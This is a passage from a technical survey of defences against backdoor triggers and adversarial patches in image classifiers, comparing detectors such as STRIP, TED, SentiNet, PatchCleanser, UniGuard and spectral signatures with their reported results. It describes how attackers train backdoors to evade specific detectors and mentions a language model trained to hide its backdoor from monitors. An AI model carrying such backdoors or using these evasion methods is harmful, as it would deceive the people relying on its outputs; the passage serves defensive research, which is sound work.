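STRIP is slightly better against patches but no better than guessing against the two subtler triggers. The type of trigger affects both detectors far more than the choice between these two datasets.

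An attacker can train a backdoor to evade SCALE-UP. Guo's group added brightened triggered images with correct labels to the training objective, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. However, this also made the backdoor so fragile that a little random noise in the image stopped it from working. A defender who expects this attack could add noise to every image.

### PSBD: switching off neurons

A defender with access to the network can disturb its neurons instead of the image. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with *dropout*, which switches off a random share of neurons. It classifies the image once without dropout and three times with it. The image is suspicious if the model's average confidence in its original label is only slightly lower with dropout.

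Their explanation is that training biases a network towards certain classes. When dropout removes many of the details that identify a clean image, the network predicts the class it is biased towards. In the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, nearly all clean images whose label changed moved to the attacker's target class. Triggered images were already in that class and stayed there. On Tiny ImageNet, most clean images moved to some other class, but triggered images kept their labels more often than clean ones did.

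Li and colleagues designed PSBD to find poisoned training images and tested it only on those. They also ran STRIP and SCALE-UP on the same images. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate, averaged over seven attacks.

| Dataset | PSBD | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% / 13.6% | 68.9% / 10.7% | 89.9% / 24.4% |
| GTSRB | 95.5% / 19.2% | 61.4% / 9.9% | 45.4% / 33.8% |
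| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% / 12.1% | 53.8% / 9.5% | 72.2% / 25.1% |

All three methods raise too many false alarms here for a busy service. PSBD would probably do worse on incoming images than on training images. Its threshold is the score that 25% of held-out clean images fall below, so about a quarter of new clean images should trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rates in the table may be lower because a network is more confident about images it has trained on, so its confidence can fall further when neurons are switched off. PSBD also uses the suspect training set to choose how many neurons to switch off, and a customer with only the finished model would need another way to choose that number.

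STRIP flagged only 5.0% of the warped images on CIFAR-10, half its rate for clean images. SCALE-UP flagged 86.9% of the warped images on CIFAR-10 but only 12.9% on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs.

### TED: following an image through the layers

In the network's early layers, a triggered picture of a cat that the model labels "truck" still has features close to those of other cats. Its features move towards those of trucks only in later layers. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents TED, a method that uses this change of neighbours to detect triggers. TED needs access to the network's layers and a set of clean images from every class.

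At every layer of the classifier, TED sorts stored clean images by how close their features are to those of the incoming image, then records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. A genuine truck might produce the ranks 3, 1, 1, 1, because a truck is always among its closest neighbours. The triggered cat, misclassified as a truck, might produce 60, 45, 20, 1. TED uses ranks because distances in layers of different sizes are not comparable. A standard outlier detector learns which lists of ranks are normal for clean images and flags the rest.

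Mo and colleagues built a hard-to-detect attack to test how well triggered images can be spotted. Its trigger differs for every image and works on only one source class, which defeats detectors that expect one dominant pattern. They gave every detector 1,000 clean images and a threshold intended to produce 5% false positives.

| Dataset | TED: detection rate | TED: false-positive rate | STRIP: detection rate |
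|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 5.5% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

Beatrix, an earlier detector that looks at correlations between features, also caught 90% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and all of them on GTSRB. However, it flagged many images whose class was unaffected by the trigger they carried: 47% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on GTSRB. Mo's group count these as false alarms because the model classifies such images correctly, but an operator might still want to know that someone is submitting triggers.

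TED was imperfect against attacks that its designers had not built. It detected 91.6% of images with input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on GTSRB. When Mo and colleagues tested TED with their own attack on larger images, its AUROC was 0.997 for 100 ImageNet classes but 0.930 for PubFig faces, although the ImageNet pictures are more varied. When a model has no backdoor, TED still flags roughly its preset share of images.

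Attackers may be able to disguise a triggered image's path through the layers. On MNIST, Mo's group tried three training objectives designed to make triggered images imitate the neighbour patterns of clean ones, and TED still caught every triggered image. But *TED-LaST* (2025), which aims to strengthen TED, describes it as vulnerable to attacks that deliberately distort these neighbour relationships. Another successor, *TED++* (2025), adapts the ranking for defenders who have very few clean images.

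### A guaranteed limit on false positives

STRIP's threshold is right only if the scores of clean images follow a normal distribution. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a calibration rule that makes no assumption about the distribution's shape and works with almost any detector's score.

The defender computes the suspicion score of *n* clean images, 1,000 by default, and chooses the highest acceptable false-positive rate α. Let F̂(λ) be the share of these clean images with a score of at most λ. The threshold is the λ for which

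F̂(λ) = 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*).

The square root adds a safety margin to the threshold, because 1,000 images might be unusually easy by chance. Without it, the threshold would cut off the top α of the clean scores. By the theorem, the true false-positive rate with this margin is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

For *n* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043. A defender who wants at most 5% false positives therefore sets the threshold so that only seven of the 1,000 clean images (0.7%) lie above it. With 1,000 images, the theorem does not cover limits stricter than 4.3%. To guarantee 1% by this formula, the defender would need more than 18,400 clean images.

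When α is smaller than the margin, the rule uses the highest clean score as the threshold. The true false-positive rate would then exceed 1% only if all 1,000 clean images missed the top 1% of scores, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. However, more attacks may pass below such a high threshold.

The guarantee requires future clean images to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration images, and the theorem provides no way to detect when these conditions fail. If a traffic camera's calibration images all show signs in daylight, clean images of signs at night may score much higher, and any share of them could exceed the threshold. Adding many frames of the same sign to the calibration set would not help much, because they are far from independent.

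The guarantee also doesn't mean that the detector will catch any triggered images, because random scores would satisfy it too. Xian and colleagues explain that nobody can prove a detection rate without assumptions about the triggered images, which the defender has never seen.

For the score itself, they measure how far an image's late-layer features **f** lie from the average **m** of the clean images:

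*s* = (**f** − **m**)ᵀ M⁻¹ (**f** − **m**).

The *Mahalanobis distance* gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features of clean images hardly vary. It does this using the matrix M, which describes how those features vary together. Estimates of M from few images are unstable, so the researchers blend the estimate with a simpler matrix that weights all directions equally.

Over their ten attacks, their method's AUROC averaged 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on GTSRB, compared with 0.69 and 0.66 for STRIP, so both methods did slightly worse on traffic signs than on photographs. Their method's lowest score was 0.71, for a source-specific trigger on GTSRB. STRIP scored only 0.61 against a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, although Gao's group had reported perfect separation for a trigger of this kind.

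### Functional attribution: can trusted images explain the answer?

Detectors that compare features can miss triggered images, because an attacker who controls training can make those images produce ordinary-looking features. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore tests whether an image depends on the same weights as images the defender trusts.

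Their program makes many slightly altered copies of the model by randomly shifting its weights around their trained values. For each copy, it records the loss on every trusted image and on the incoming image. The true label of the incoming image is unknown, so the program uses the label the original model predicted. It then measures how closely the losses rise and fall together.

Clean pictures of airplanes might all rely on the same wing detector inside the network. An altered copy of the network with a worse wing detector then has a higher loss on all of them. A triggered picture labelled "airplane" relies on a trigger detector instead, so its loss changes independently of theirs. To check a new image, the program measures how closely its loss changes match those of each trusted image across the altered copies. It averages these results within each class and keeps the highest average. If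 even that average is low, the image is suspicious.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to use weights that matter little for classifying clean images, because planting it would otherwise have reduced accuracy on those images. In practice, the classifier uses some of the same weights for both clean and triggered images.

They report a *defence effectiveness rating*, which also allows a comparison with methods that remove backdoors:

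rating = (max(0, drop in attack success) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2.

A rejected image counts as neither a successful attack nor a correct classification. For example, a model might have 93% clean accuracy and 98% attack success. If a detector catches 95% of the successful attacks and rejects 4% of the correctly classified clean images, attack success falls by 0.931 and clean accuracy by 0.037, which gives a rating of 0.95. Rejecting no images gives 0.5 and rejecting every image gives 0.525, so only ratings above about 0.5 indicate a useful detector.

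The main test covered seven attacks and four datasets, with 5% of the training images poisoned. Problems with the public models ruled out some combinations, leaving 25. The method's average rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the next best method.

| Dataset | Functional attribution | STRIP | Functional attribution on a whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.780 | 0.975 |
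| CIFAR-100 | 0.919 | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB | 0.939 | 0.824 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.914 | 0.863 | 0.965 |
| All | 0.928 | 0.833 | 0.972 |

The version in the last column waits until many images have arrived, then groups those that behave alike. It does better because triggered images resemble one another, but it can't stop the first attack.

The ratings vary little between datasets, and STRIP did better on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. ANP, which removes backdoors by pruning neurons, nearly matched functional attribution on CIFAR-10 with a score of 0.931, but it fell to 0.593 on Tiny ImageNet. The comparison did not include TED or the method of Xian and colleagues, so functional attribution's lead over the best feature-based detectors on images is unknown. Keenan's group did compare functional attribution with TED on language models. On one that was trained to hide its backdoor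 from feature-based detectors, functional attribution had an AUROC of 1.000 and TED had 0.910.

The ratings are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold that maximised each detector's rating. This requires examples of the attack, which a real defender would not have. With 0.1% of the training images poisoned, the best rating for single images fell to 0.63, against 0.59 for the best competing method. Part of that fall may come from the formula, since a backdoor that works on 40% of images can't produce a rating above 0.70 even with perfect detection. The method also needs many passes through altered models, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then using their method only on the images it flags.

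### Images that mislead a clean model

*Adversarial examples* can also cause unusual processing. These are images with small pixel changes, optimised to make an untampered model misclassify them. Keenan's group compared how the losses varied in one CIFAR-10 model and found that clean images, triggered images and adversarial examples formed separate groups.

In an exploratory experiment, the research group EleutherAI tried a simpler detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and those of normal images. It detected adversarial examples on a standard classifier with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist them. A second detector, which estimates how much each internal feature affects the output, did only slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier.

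EleutherAI did not test the detectors against attackers who try to evade them. An attacker who knows that a detector measures feature distance can search for pixel changes that mislead the classifier while keeping this distance small. The AUROC of 0.8 therefore applies only to attackers who do not try to avoid detection.

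## How are adversarial patches detected, and can one detector catch both attacks?

Most patch detectors test whether a small region of the image determines the label. They paste the suspicious region onto other images, or cover parts of the image in turn, and check whether the label changes. A small backdoor trigger controls the label the same way a patch does, so one detector can catch both. Triggers that spread over the whole image need a different kind of detector.

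### SentiNet: pasting the suspicious region onto other images

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) is designed to detect any attack that fits into a small region of an image and works on many images. It needs access to the network's gradients and about 100 clean images, but no examples of attacks. It processes each incoming image as follows.

1. Classify the image, then cut it into segments and classify each segment separately. Note the two most confident labels that differ from the image's own.
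2. Compute a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the image's label, using a standard method called Grad-CAM. Keep the areas above 15% of the map's maximum.
3. Subtract the areas that matter for the two other labels. On a portrait with a trigger, this removes the face and leaves the trigger.
4. Paste the remaining region onto the clean images and count how many of them now receive the suspicious image's label.
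5. Fill the same region with random noise, paste it again, and record the model's average confidence.

SentiNet needs the noise test because a large region can change labels just by hiding the objects behind it. If the region's original contents change most labels, but the model stays confident when noise replaces them, the contents are responsible for the changes. Ordinary regions rarely score high on both measures. SentiNet fits a curve to the outer edge of the scores for clean images and flags any image whose scores fall too far beyond it.

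The detection rates below count only the attacks that fooled the model.

| Attack | Task and network | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor trigger on a portrait | Face recognition, VGG16 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Backdoor trigger (a yellow flower) on a stop sign | Traffic signs, Faster R-CNN | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial patch | ImageNet, VGG16 | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two adversarial patches | ImageNet, VGG16 | 99.2% | 4.8% |
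| Printed adversarial patch | ImageNet, VGG16 | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The poor result on traffic signs is probably due more to the network than to the signs. Chou and colleagues explain that Faster R-CNN produces a coarser heat map, so the region they cut out often included parts of the image unrelated to the trigger.

For the printed patch, they filmed a banana with the "toaster" sticker from Brown's group beside it (541 frames) and without it (610 frames). A majority vote over every ten frames would have accepted the whole clean video and rejected the whole attacked one. But every frame shows the same banana, and every attacked frame shows the same sticker, so the frames are much weaker evidence than 1,151 separate photographs would be.

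An attacker who knows about SentiNet can try to keep the patch out of the heat map. Chou and colleagues optimised patches to fool the model while shrinking their area on the map. At the best balance, only about 10% of attempts achieved both goals. Trying to move the heat map to another part of the picture also failed, because changes inside a small region affected the map only near that region.

Large patches are harder for SentiNet to detect. Some partly transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the image escaped detection and still fooled the model 90% of the time. SentiNet may also miss a patch made for one particular image, since pasting it onto other images would have little effect. Each check took about 2.5 seconds, which is too slow for a self-driving car, and most of that time was spent cutting the image into segments.

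### Covering each part of the image in turn

SentiNet withstood the attacks that its designers tried, but someone else may find a better one, as happened with earlier patch defences. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple attacks with full access to the model easily broke most of them. The paper therefore proposed the first *certified* defence against patches, which comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can succeed on certain images.

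Masking is a simple way to get such a proof. If the defender covers the patch completely, its contents can't affect the classification. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the detector covers every part of the image in turn.

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, trained classifiers to cope with partly covered images. To protect a 28 × 28 digit against a 5 × 5 patch, they slide a 7 × 7 grey square over it one pixel at a time and classify the digit at each of the 22 × 22 positions. Because the square is two pixels wider than the patch, it hides the patch completely at nine neighbouring positions, which form a 3 × 3 block. (For a patch at the very edge of the image, this requires extra positions where the square extends past the border.)

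Each 3 × 3 block of positions then votes for a class if the model's average confidence in that class, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold. Otherwise the block abstains. The detector raises an alarm if two different classes receive votes.

If every block votes for the correct class on the clean image, an attacker who adds a patch cannot get a wrong label accepted, even with full knowledge of the model and the detector. At least one block hides the patch at all nine positions, so it still votes for the correct class. If the patch makes any other block vote for a wrong class, two classes have votes and the detector raises an alarm. Otherwise, only the correct class has votes, and it becomes the label.

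*Certified accuracy* is the share of clean test images that meet this condition. It is a lower limit, because other images may also be safe. The guarantee covers a single patch of a known maximum size and shape, and it allows the detector to reject the attacked image instead of labelling it correctly. The argument does not depend on the model being untampered, so it should also apply to a backdoor trigger that fits under the square, but McCoyd and colleagues did not test backdoored models.

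A threshold that gives higher certified accuracy also causes more false alarms. In the table, clean accuracy is the share of clean images that receive the correct label and raise no alarm.

| Dataset | Accuracy without masking | Low threshold: clean / certified | High threshold: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 95.1% / 94.9% | 99.4% / 64.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.8% | 85.4% / 84.3% | 93.9% / 42.0% |
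| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 78.8% / 77.6% | 92.4% / 43.8% |

At the low threshold, masking lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on MNIST, 8.4 on Fashion-MNIST and 13.7 on CIFAR-10, probably mostly through false alarms. The false-positive rates can't have been higher than 4.9%, 14.6% and 21.2% respectively, since those are the total shares of clean images that were not labelled correctly. Patch size does not explain the difference between datasets, because a 5 × 5 patch covers 3.2% of an MNIST image and 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image.

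In these results, colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and greyscale pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) were both harder to protect than digits. At the high threshold, certified accuracy was slightly lower on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

### Masking larger images

Classifying an image hundreds of times is slow, and larger images need many more positions. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, therefore mask the network's features instead of the pixels. They use a network in which each feature depends on an area of only 33 × 33 pixels, so a small patch can affect only a small block of features. The mask must be

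⌈(*p* + *r* − 1) / *s*⌉

features wide, where *p* is the width of the patch, *r* the width of the area that each feature depends on, and *s* the distance between neighbouring areas, all in pixels. The brackets mean rounding up. For example, if *p* is 32, *r* is 33 and *s* is 8, the mask is 8 features wide.

The network computes the features once and reruns only the final classification for each mask position. The detector raises an alarm if any masked version gets a different label from the unmasked image with confidence above a threshold τ. A clean image is certified if every masked version gets the correct label with confidence above τ. According to Xiang and Mittal, the method of McCoyd's group takes 100 times as much computation.

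The table gives clean and certified accuracy for one square patch, which covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image and 2% of the others.

| Dataset | Classes | τ = 0.8: clean / certified | τ = 0.5: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 84.8% / 68.9% | 78.0% / 76.3% |
| ImageNette | 10 | 96.9% / 87.7% | 95.3% / 92.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 62.9% / 28.0% | 60.9% / 39.0% |

ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, has photographs of the same size, but its certified accuracy at the lower threshold is 54 percentage points higher. The gap is more likely due to ImageNet's 1,000 classes than to its large colour photographs. Many of those classes are similar, so hiding a few features can more easily change the label or lower the model's confidence.

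The low clean accuracy on ImageNet probably comes mostly from wrong labels rather than false alarms. Lowering τ produces more alarms, but it reduced clean accuracy there by only two percentage points, compared with almost seven on CIFAR-10. Neither Xiang and Mittal nor McCoyd's group tested SVHN, so their results do not show how well masking protects colour pictures of digits.

Using a wider mask and moving it in larger steps also saves time. *PatchCleanser* proves that a mask of width *p* + *s* − 1, moved *s* pixels at a time, will cover a patch of width *p* at some position. On a 224 × 224 image with a 32 × 32 patch, a mask the size of the patch, moved one pixel at a time, needs 193 × 193 positions, or 37,249 classifications. A 64 × 64 mask moved 33 pixels at a time needs only 36 classifications.

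Wider masks also hide more of the picture, which makes it harder to classify. In tests of a later method, *CertMask* (2025), a ResNet classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 68.5% to 54.3% when the mask width rose from 56 to 120.

### Recovering the correct label

An alarm is useful if a driver can take over, but some systems must still return a label. When the masked versions of an image get different labels, *PatchCleanser* tests each mask that gave a minority label by keeping it in place and adding a second mask at each position in turn. If all these double-masked images get the same label, the method assumes the first mask hid the patch and returns that label. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label from the first round.

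PatchCleanser always gives the correct answer if its classifier would label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. This condition held for 62.1% of ImageNet test images. The share for PatchGuard++ was much lower, even though it only has to raise an alarm, which is easier than recovering the label. One likely reason is that PatchCleanser works with any classifier, whereas PatchGuard++ requires a network whose features each depend on a small area of the image.

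These certificates apply to test images that the defender knows to be clean, but an operator has only the incoming image, which may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a clean image is certified and a patch then changes its label, the two-mask check can't certify the patched image. The mask that covers the patch restores the original label, so the masked versions can't all agree with the patched image's label. The operator would therefore receive the recovered label without a certificate.

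MRCert tests combinations of up to four masks to close this gap. If labels disagree when two masks are applied, it looks for a single mask that keeps the label the same whichever two masks are added to it. If it finds one, it treats the image as having one patch, returns the label and checks whether it can certify that label. On attacked ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide, MRCert reached a certified accuracy of 35.1%, while PatchCURE, the best earlier method, failed completely. The guarantee assumes that every image is either clean or has only one patch.

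### Learning what patches look like

A learned detector is a classifier trained on pictures with and without patches. It can be fast and accurate on patches like those in its training data, but an attacker can make different ones.

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) added ten different patches to photographs from ImageNet and from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They used a standard network to extract features from each picture, then trained a simple classifier on those features to detect whether the picture contained a patch.

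When the training and test sets used the same patch, the best combination was right 99.3% of the time on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. When detectors were trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best combination averaged 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Both tests used the same clean pictures, so the additional errors must be mostly missed patches. Accuracy on unfamiliar patches also depended on the training patch, ranging from 73% to 84% on ImageNet.

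Different combinations did best on familiar and unfamiliar patches. Features from VGG16 worked better for familiar patches, while those from a vision transformer worked better for unfamiliar ones. A developer who tests only on familiar patches could therefore choose a detector that is worse at catching new ones.

Kumar and Agarwal then added ordinary image noise, such as random bright and dark pixels, to the test images. The detectors had not been trained on noisy images, and their accuracy on unfamiliar patches fell by about six percentage points, to 73.7% on COCO and 71.3% on ImageNet. Training with common image alterations, such as changed colours or blanked-out areas, made little difference.

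The patches also succeeded more often in noisy pictures. They made a ResNet-18 classifier output the attacker's class for 46.1% of pictures without noise and about 78% with it. For a vision transformer, the share rose from 0.7% to at most 5.7%. Noise alone would also cause errors, but there is no particular reason to expect those errors to favour the attacker's class, so noise probably strengthens the patches.

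An earlier detector, AdvPatchXAI, is designed to handle unfamiliar patches. Kumar and Agarwal (2025), in *A Unified, Resilient, and Explainable Adversarial Patch Detector*, train it with a penalty for redundancy between the features of different parts of the image. The detector learns a set of typical visual parts, called prototypes, and bases its decision on a few of them, so it can show which places in the image led to an alarm. They report that it handles new patches, even when the images also have types of corruption that it has not seen before.

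### UniGuard: following the path through the network

Backdoor triggers and adversarial examples both have to change how a network processes an image. *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents UniGuard, which uses this change to detect both. It compares an image's path through the network's layers with the paths of clean images.

UniGuard first compresses the features from each layer to a list of the same length, 400 numbers in the paper's example. A small LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences, processes these lists in layer order and summarises the path in 60 numbers. A Fourier transform then re-expresses the summary as a mix of frequencies. A detector trained only on clean images learns a boundary around their summaries and flags any image whose summary falls outside it. Training on 100 clean images was enough for reasonable results.

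The table shows results for backdoored CIFAR-10 models with the false-positive rate set to 1%. The last row uses the attack that Mo and colleagues designed to defeat earlier detectors.

| Trigger | Detection rate | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| White square (*BadNets*) | 99.2% | 0.6% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Warp (*WaNet*) | 99.3% | 0.8% |
| Image-specific noise | 98.7% | 1.0% |
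| Image-specific trigger, one source class | 99.0% | 1.0% |

On an untampered CIFAR-10 model, UniGuard caught between 96.4% and 98.4% of adversarial examples from seven attack methods, with a false-positive rate of 0.85%. TED, which also follows images through the model's layers, caught only 51.5% of the examples from one of the simplest methods and missed about half of the blended triggers. On Tiny ImageNet, UniGuard detected 99.3% of images with a patch trigger and at least 97.3% of adversarial examples from three methods, so there was little sign that the larger dataset was harder.

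The order of the layers seems essential. When Fu and colleagues removed the LSTM, the detection rate for the attack from Mo's group fell from 99.0% to 1.8%, hardly better than flagging images at random.

UniGuard was also tested against attackers who knew how it worked. One trained a backdoored model so that triggered images had nearly the same path summaries as clean ones. With its false-positive rate set to 5%, UniGuard still caught 89.4% of the triggered images, but it flagged 8.3% of the clean ones. Trying to make adversarial examples imitate clean paths reduced the attack's success rate from 85% to 16%.

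The seven methods make small changes to the pixels, either across the whole image or at scattered points, and none of them produces an adversarial patch. A patch must also change the network's processing to change the label, so UniGuard may well detect it, but Fu and colleagues did not test this.

### Patches that look like backdoor triggers

A backdoor trigger can be an ordinary object, and an adversarial patch can also look natural, although those from Brown's group usually look strange. In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues found pictures of flowers that act on untampered models much as a trigger acts on a backdoored one. In a survey of 250 people, 90% said that such a flower looked natural, compared with 12% for a patch from Brown's group.

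The flower patches covered 10% to 20% of the image. Doan and colleagues found one using only 100 photographs, and it made a network classify 94.2% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as "pineapple". The attack also caused up to 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.3% of PubFig faces to be assigned to the chosen class. Another flower succeeded on at least 91.8% of the ImageNet images at each of nine positions.

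The networks were responding to something specific in the successful flowers, not just to part of the picture being hidden. Ordinary flower pictures of similar size raised the error rate on 1,000 ImageNet photographs only from 21% to 30%, counting all wrong labels, including those the attacker did not choose.

As with the patch attacks on clean TrojAI models, the weakness comes from ordinary training, but a detector that examines incoming images can work regardless of how the weakness arose. SentiNet, for example, should respond to one of these flowers as it does to a planted trigger, since pasting either one into other images changes their labels. This is a prediction, because Doan and colleagues tested only certified defences and networks trained to resist patches.

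Those defences did badly. The best of four certified methods could guarantee the correct label for only 3.5% of ImageNet validation images, because hiding such a large patch also hides much of the picture. One network trained to resist patches kept 80.4% accuracy under an ordinary patch attack, but only 13.8% when the attack used a flower of the same size.

### Where a single detector fails

Brown's patches, the flowers and the simplest backdoor triggers all occupy a small region and work on many images. SentiNet relies on both properties, but masking relies only on the small region, so its guarantee also covers a patch made for a single image.

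Neither method suits a trigger that spreads over the whole picture. A faint Hello Kitty cartoon or a *WaNet* warp has no separate region that SentiNet could cut out, and a mask large enough to hide the trigger would cover the whole picture. STRIP can detect the cartoon in some models but not the warp. UniGuard detected both, but its performance on adversarial patches is unknown.

An operator who wants evidence of protection against all these attacks would currently have to run at least two detectors, which would increase false alarms. If SentiNet flagged 4.8% of clean photographs, as it did on ImageNet, and UniGuard flagged 1%, together they would flag up to 5.8%.

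## Can poisoned images be found in the training set?

A defender who has the training data can usually find the poisoned images, because a network trained on that data tends to give them different features from clean images with the same label. But an attacker who plans for this can hide much of the difference. One widely used detector also discards thousands of clean images from an unpoisoned training set.

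Suppose an attacker has added pictures of airplanes with a trigger to the class "bird". The trained network labels the real birds "bird" because of their feathers and beaks, and the airplanes because of the trigger. The features in its late layers reflect this difference, so the airplanes should form their own group. Researchers call this assumption *latent separability*.

The assumption concerns the network's features rather than raw pixels. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) separated clean from poisoned MNIST images with 99.97% accuracy by sorting them into two groups based on the network's features, but with only 58.6% accuracy when it used raw pixels.

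### Splitting each class in two

Their method, *activation clustering*, needs no clean images.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the features of every training image in the last hidden layer.
2. Within each class, compress the features to ten numbers per image.
3. Split the class with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so that the images lie as close as possible to the nearer one.
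4. Check whether one of the groups, normally the smaller, is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two groups even in a clean class. The quickest check is to compare the groups' sizes. When 15% of an MNIST class was poisoned, the smaller group held about 15% of the images, while clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30. A class with 30% poisoned images could therefore look clean if size were the only check.

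A slower check is to train a second network without the suspicious group and then use it to label that group. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the second network's labels matched the given ones for at most 5% of the images in poisoned groups and at least 57% in clean groups.

Activation clustering made no errors on American traffic signs when 15% or 33% of the attacked class was poisoned. It was also 99.9% accurate on a class that combined sevens, eights and nines and contained poisoned images made from three other digits. The network was trained to give the sevens and eights the same label, so their features stayed fairly close together.

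Activation clustering often misses poisoned images when they are rare. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested six known attacks on CIFAR-10, each with only 150 poisoned images, about 3% of the target class. Activation clustering found every poisoned image in the attack that used a fixed patch, but a third or fewer in each of the other five. These results are averages of three runs, so a third may well mean that the method worked in one run and failed in the other two.

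### Scoring each image

*Spectral signatures* replaces the two groups with a score for each image. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from the idea that a cluster of poisoned images stretches the class's features in one direction. For each class, they compute the average features **m** and the direction **v** in which the features vary most. The score of an image with features **f** is

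*s* = ((**f** − **m**) · **v**)².

The defender sets an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images from every class, and trains a new network on the rest.

For example, suppose a class has four clean images with features (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and one poisoned image with features (5, 0). The average is (1, 0), and the features vary most along the first axis. Each image's score is its squared distance from the average along that axis, so the clean images score 1, 1, 0 and 4, and the poisoned one scores 16. A defender who allows for one poisoned image and removes 1.5 times that number, rounded up to two, removes the poisoned image and the clean image that scored 4.

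Tran and colleagues also prove that the score reliably separates poisoned from clean images when the two groups' average features are far enough apart. Let ε be the share of poisoned images in the class, and let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of either group's features in any direction. If the squared distance between the averages is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold on the score misclassifies less than a share ε of each group. The required distance is about 11σ when 5% of the images are poisoned and about 24σ when 1% are. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so detection can succeed at smaller distances. Rare poison is still harder to find because a few images barely affect the direction of greatest variance.

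In one set of CIFAR-10 tests with 250 poisoned images, one round of removal often eliminated all of them. In the worst case among the main results, 57 remained, but the retrained network assigned only 2.0% of triggered images to the target class, down from 74.2% before removal. The figure for a network trained on clean data was 1.2%. Removal and retraining can therefore disable a backdoor even when the detector misses some poisoned images.

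### The cost of removing a fixed share

The removal rule applies to every class because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. If the defender allows for up to 250 poisoned images, the rule removes 375 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are clean, which is 7% of the original training set.

The rule discards just as many images when none are poisoned. In the small example above, it would remove two of the four clean images even without the poisoned one. When Qi and colleagues ran spectral signatures on the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 training set, it discarded 15% of the images, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9% after retraining. Accuracy probably falls mostly on unusual examples, since clean images with high scores are by definition far from their class average.

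Activation clustering discarded nothing in the same test, because it checks whether a class looks poisoned before discarding any images. SPECTRE, which builds on spectral signatures by estimating more robustly how clean features vary, discarded 1.5%.

### CCA-UD: testing what a group does

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2024) changes both the grouping and the test for poison. Its method, CCA-UD, works on each class separately, reducing each image's features to two numbers and finding dense regions. An image belongs to a dense region if at least 20 images, including itself, lie within a set distance of it. Overlapping regions merge into one group. The number of groups is not fixed in advance, so a varied clean class can form several groups, and a small set of poisoned images can form its own. The method treats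 the few images outside every group as suspicious.

CCA-UD then ignores the size of each group. It computes

**d** = (average features of the group) − (average features of clean images of that class)

and adds **d** to the features of clean images from the other classes. If the group is clean, **d** is small and the labels should stay the same. If it is poisoned, **d** contains the trigger's features and moves many of these images into the attacked class. CCA-UD flags the group if the share that moves exceeds a threshold. This requires a small set of clean images from every class, which activation clustering does not need.

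| Dataset | Attack | Detection rate | False-positive rate, attacked class | False-positive rate, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small patch | 98.3% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| GTSRB (16 classes) | Faint stripes | 96.5% | 5.8% | about 8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Brightness gradient, correct labels | 100% | 5.3% | about 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of three attacks | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| YouTube Face (12 people) | Patch | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

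Guo and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged as close as possible to 5% of held-out clean images, which is why the rates on the first three datasets are near 5%. Detection was no harder on photographs than on digits in these tests, though the attacks and networks also differed.

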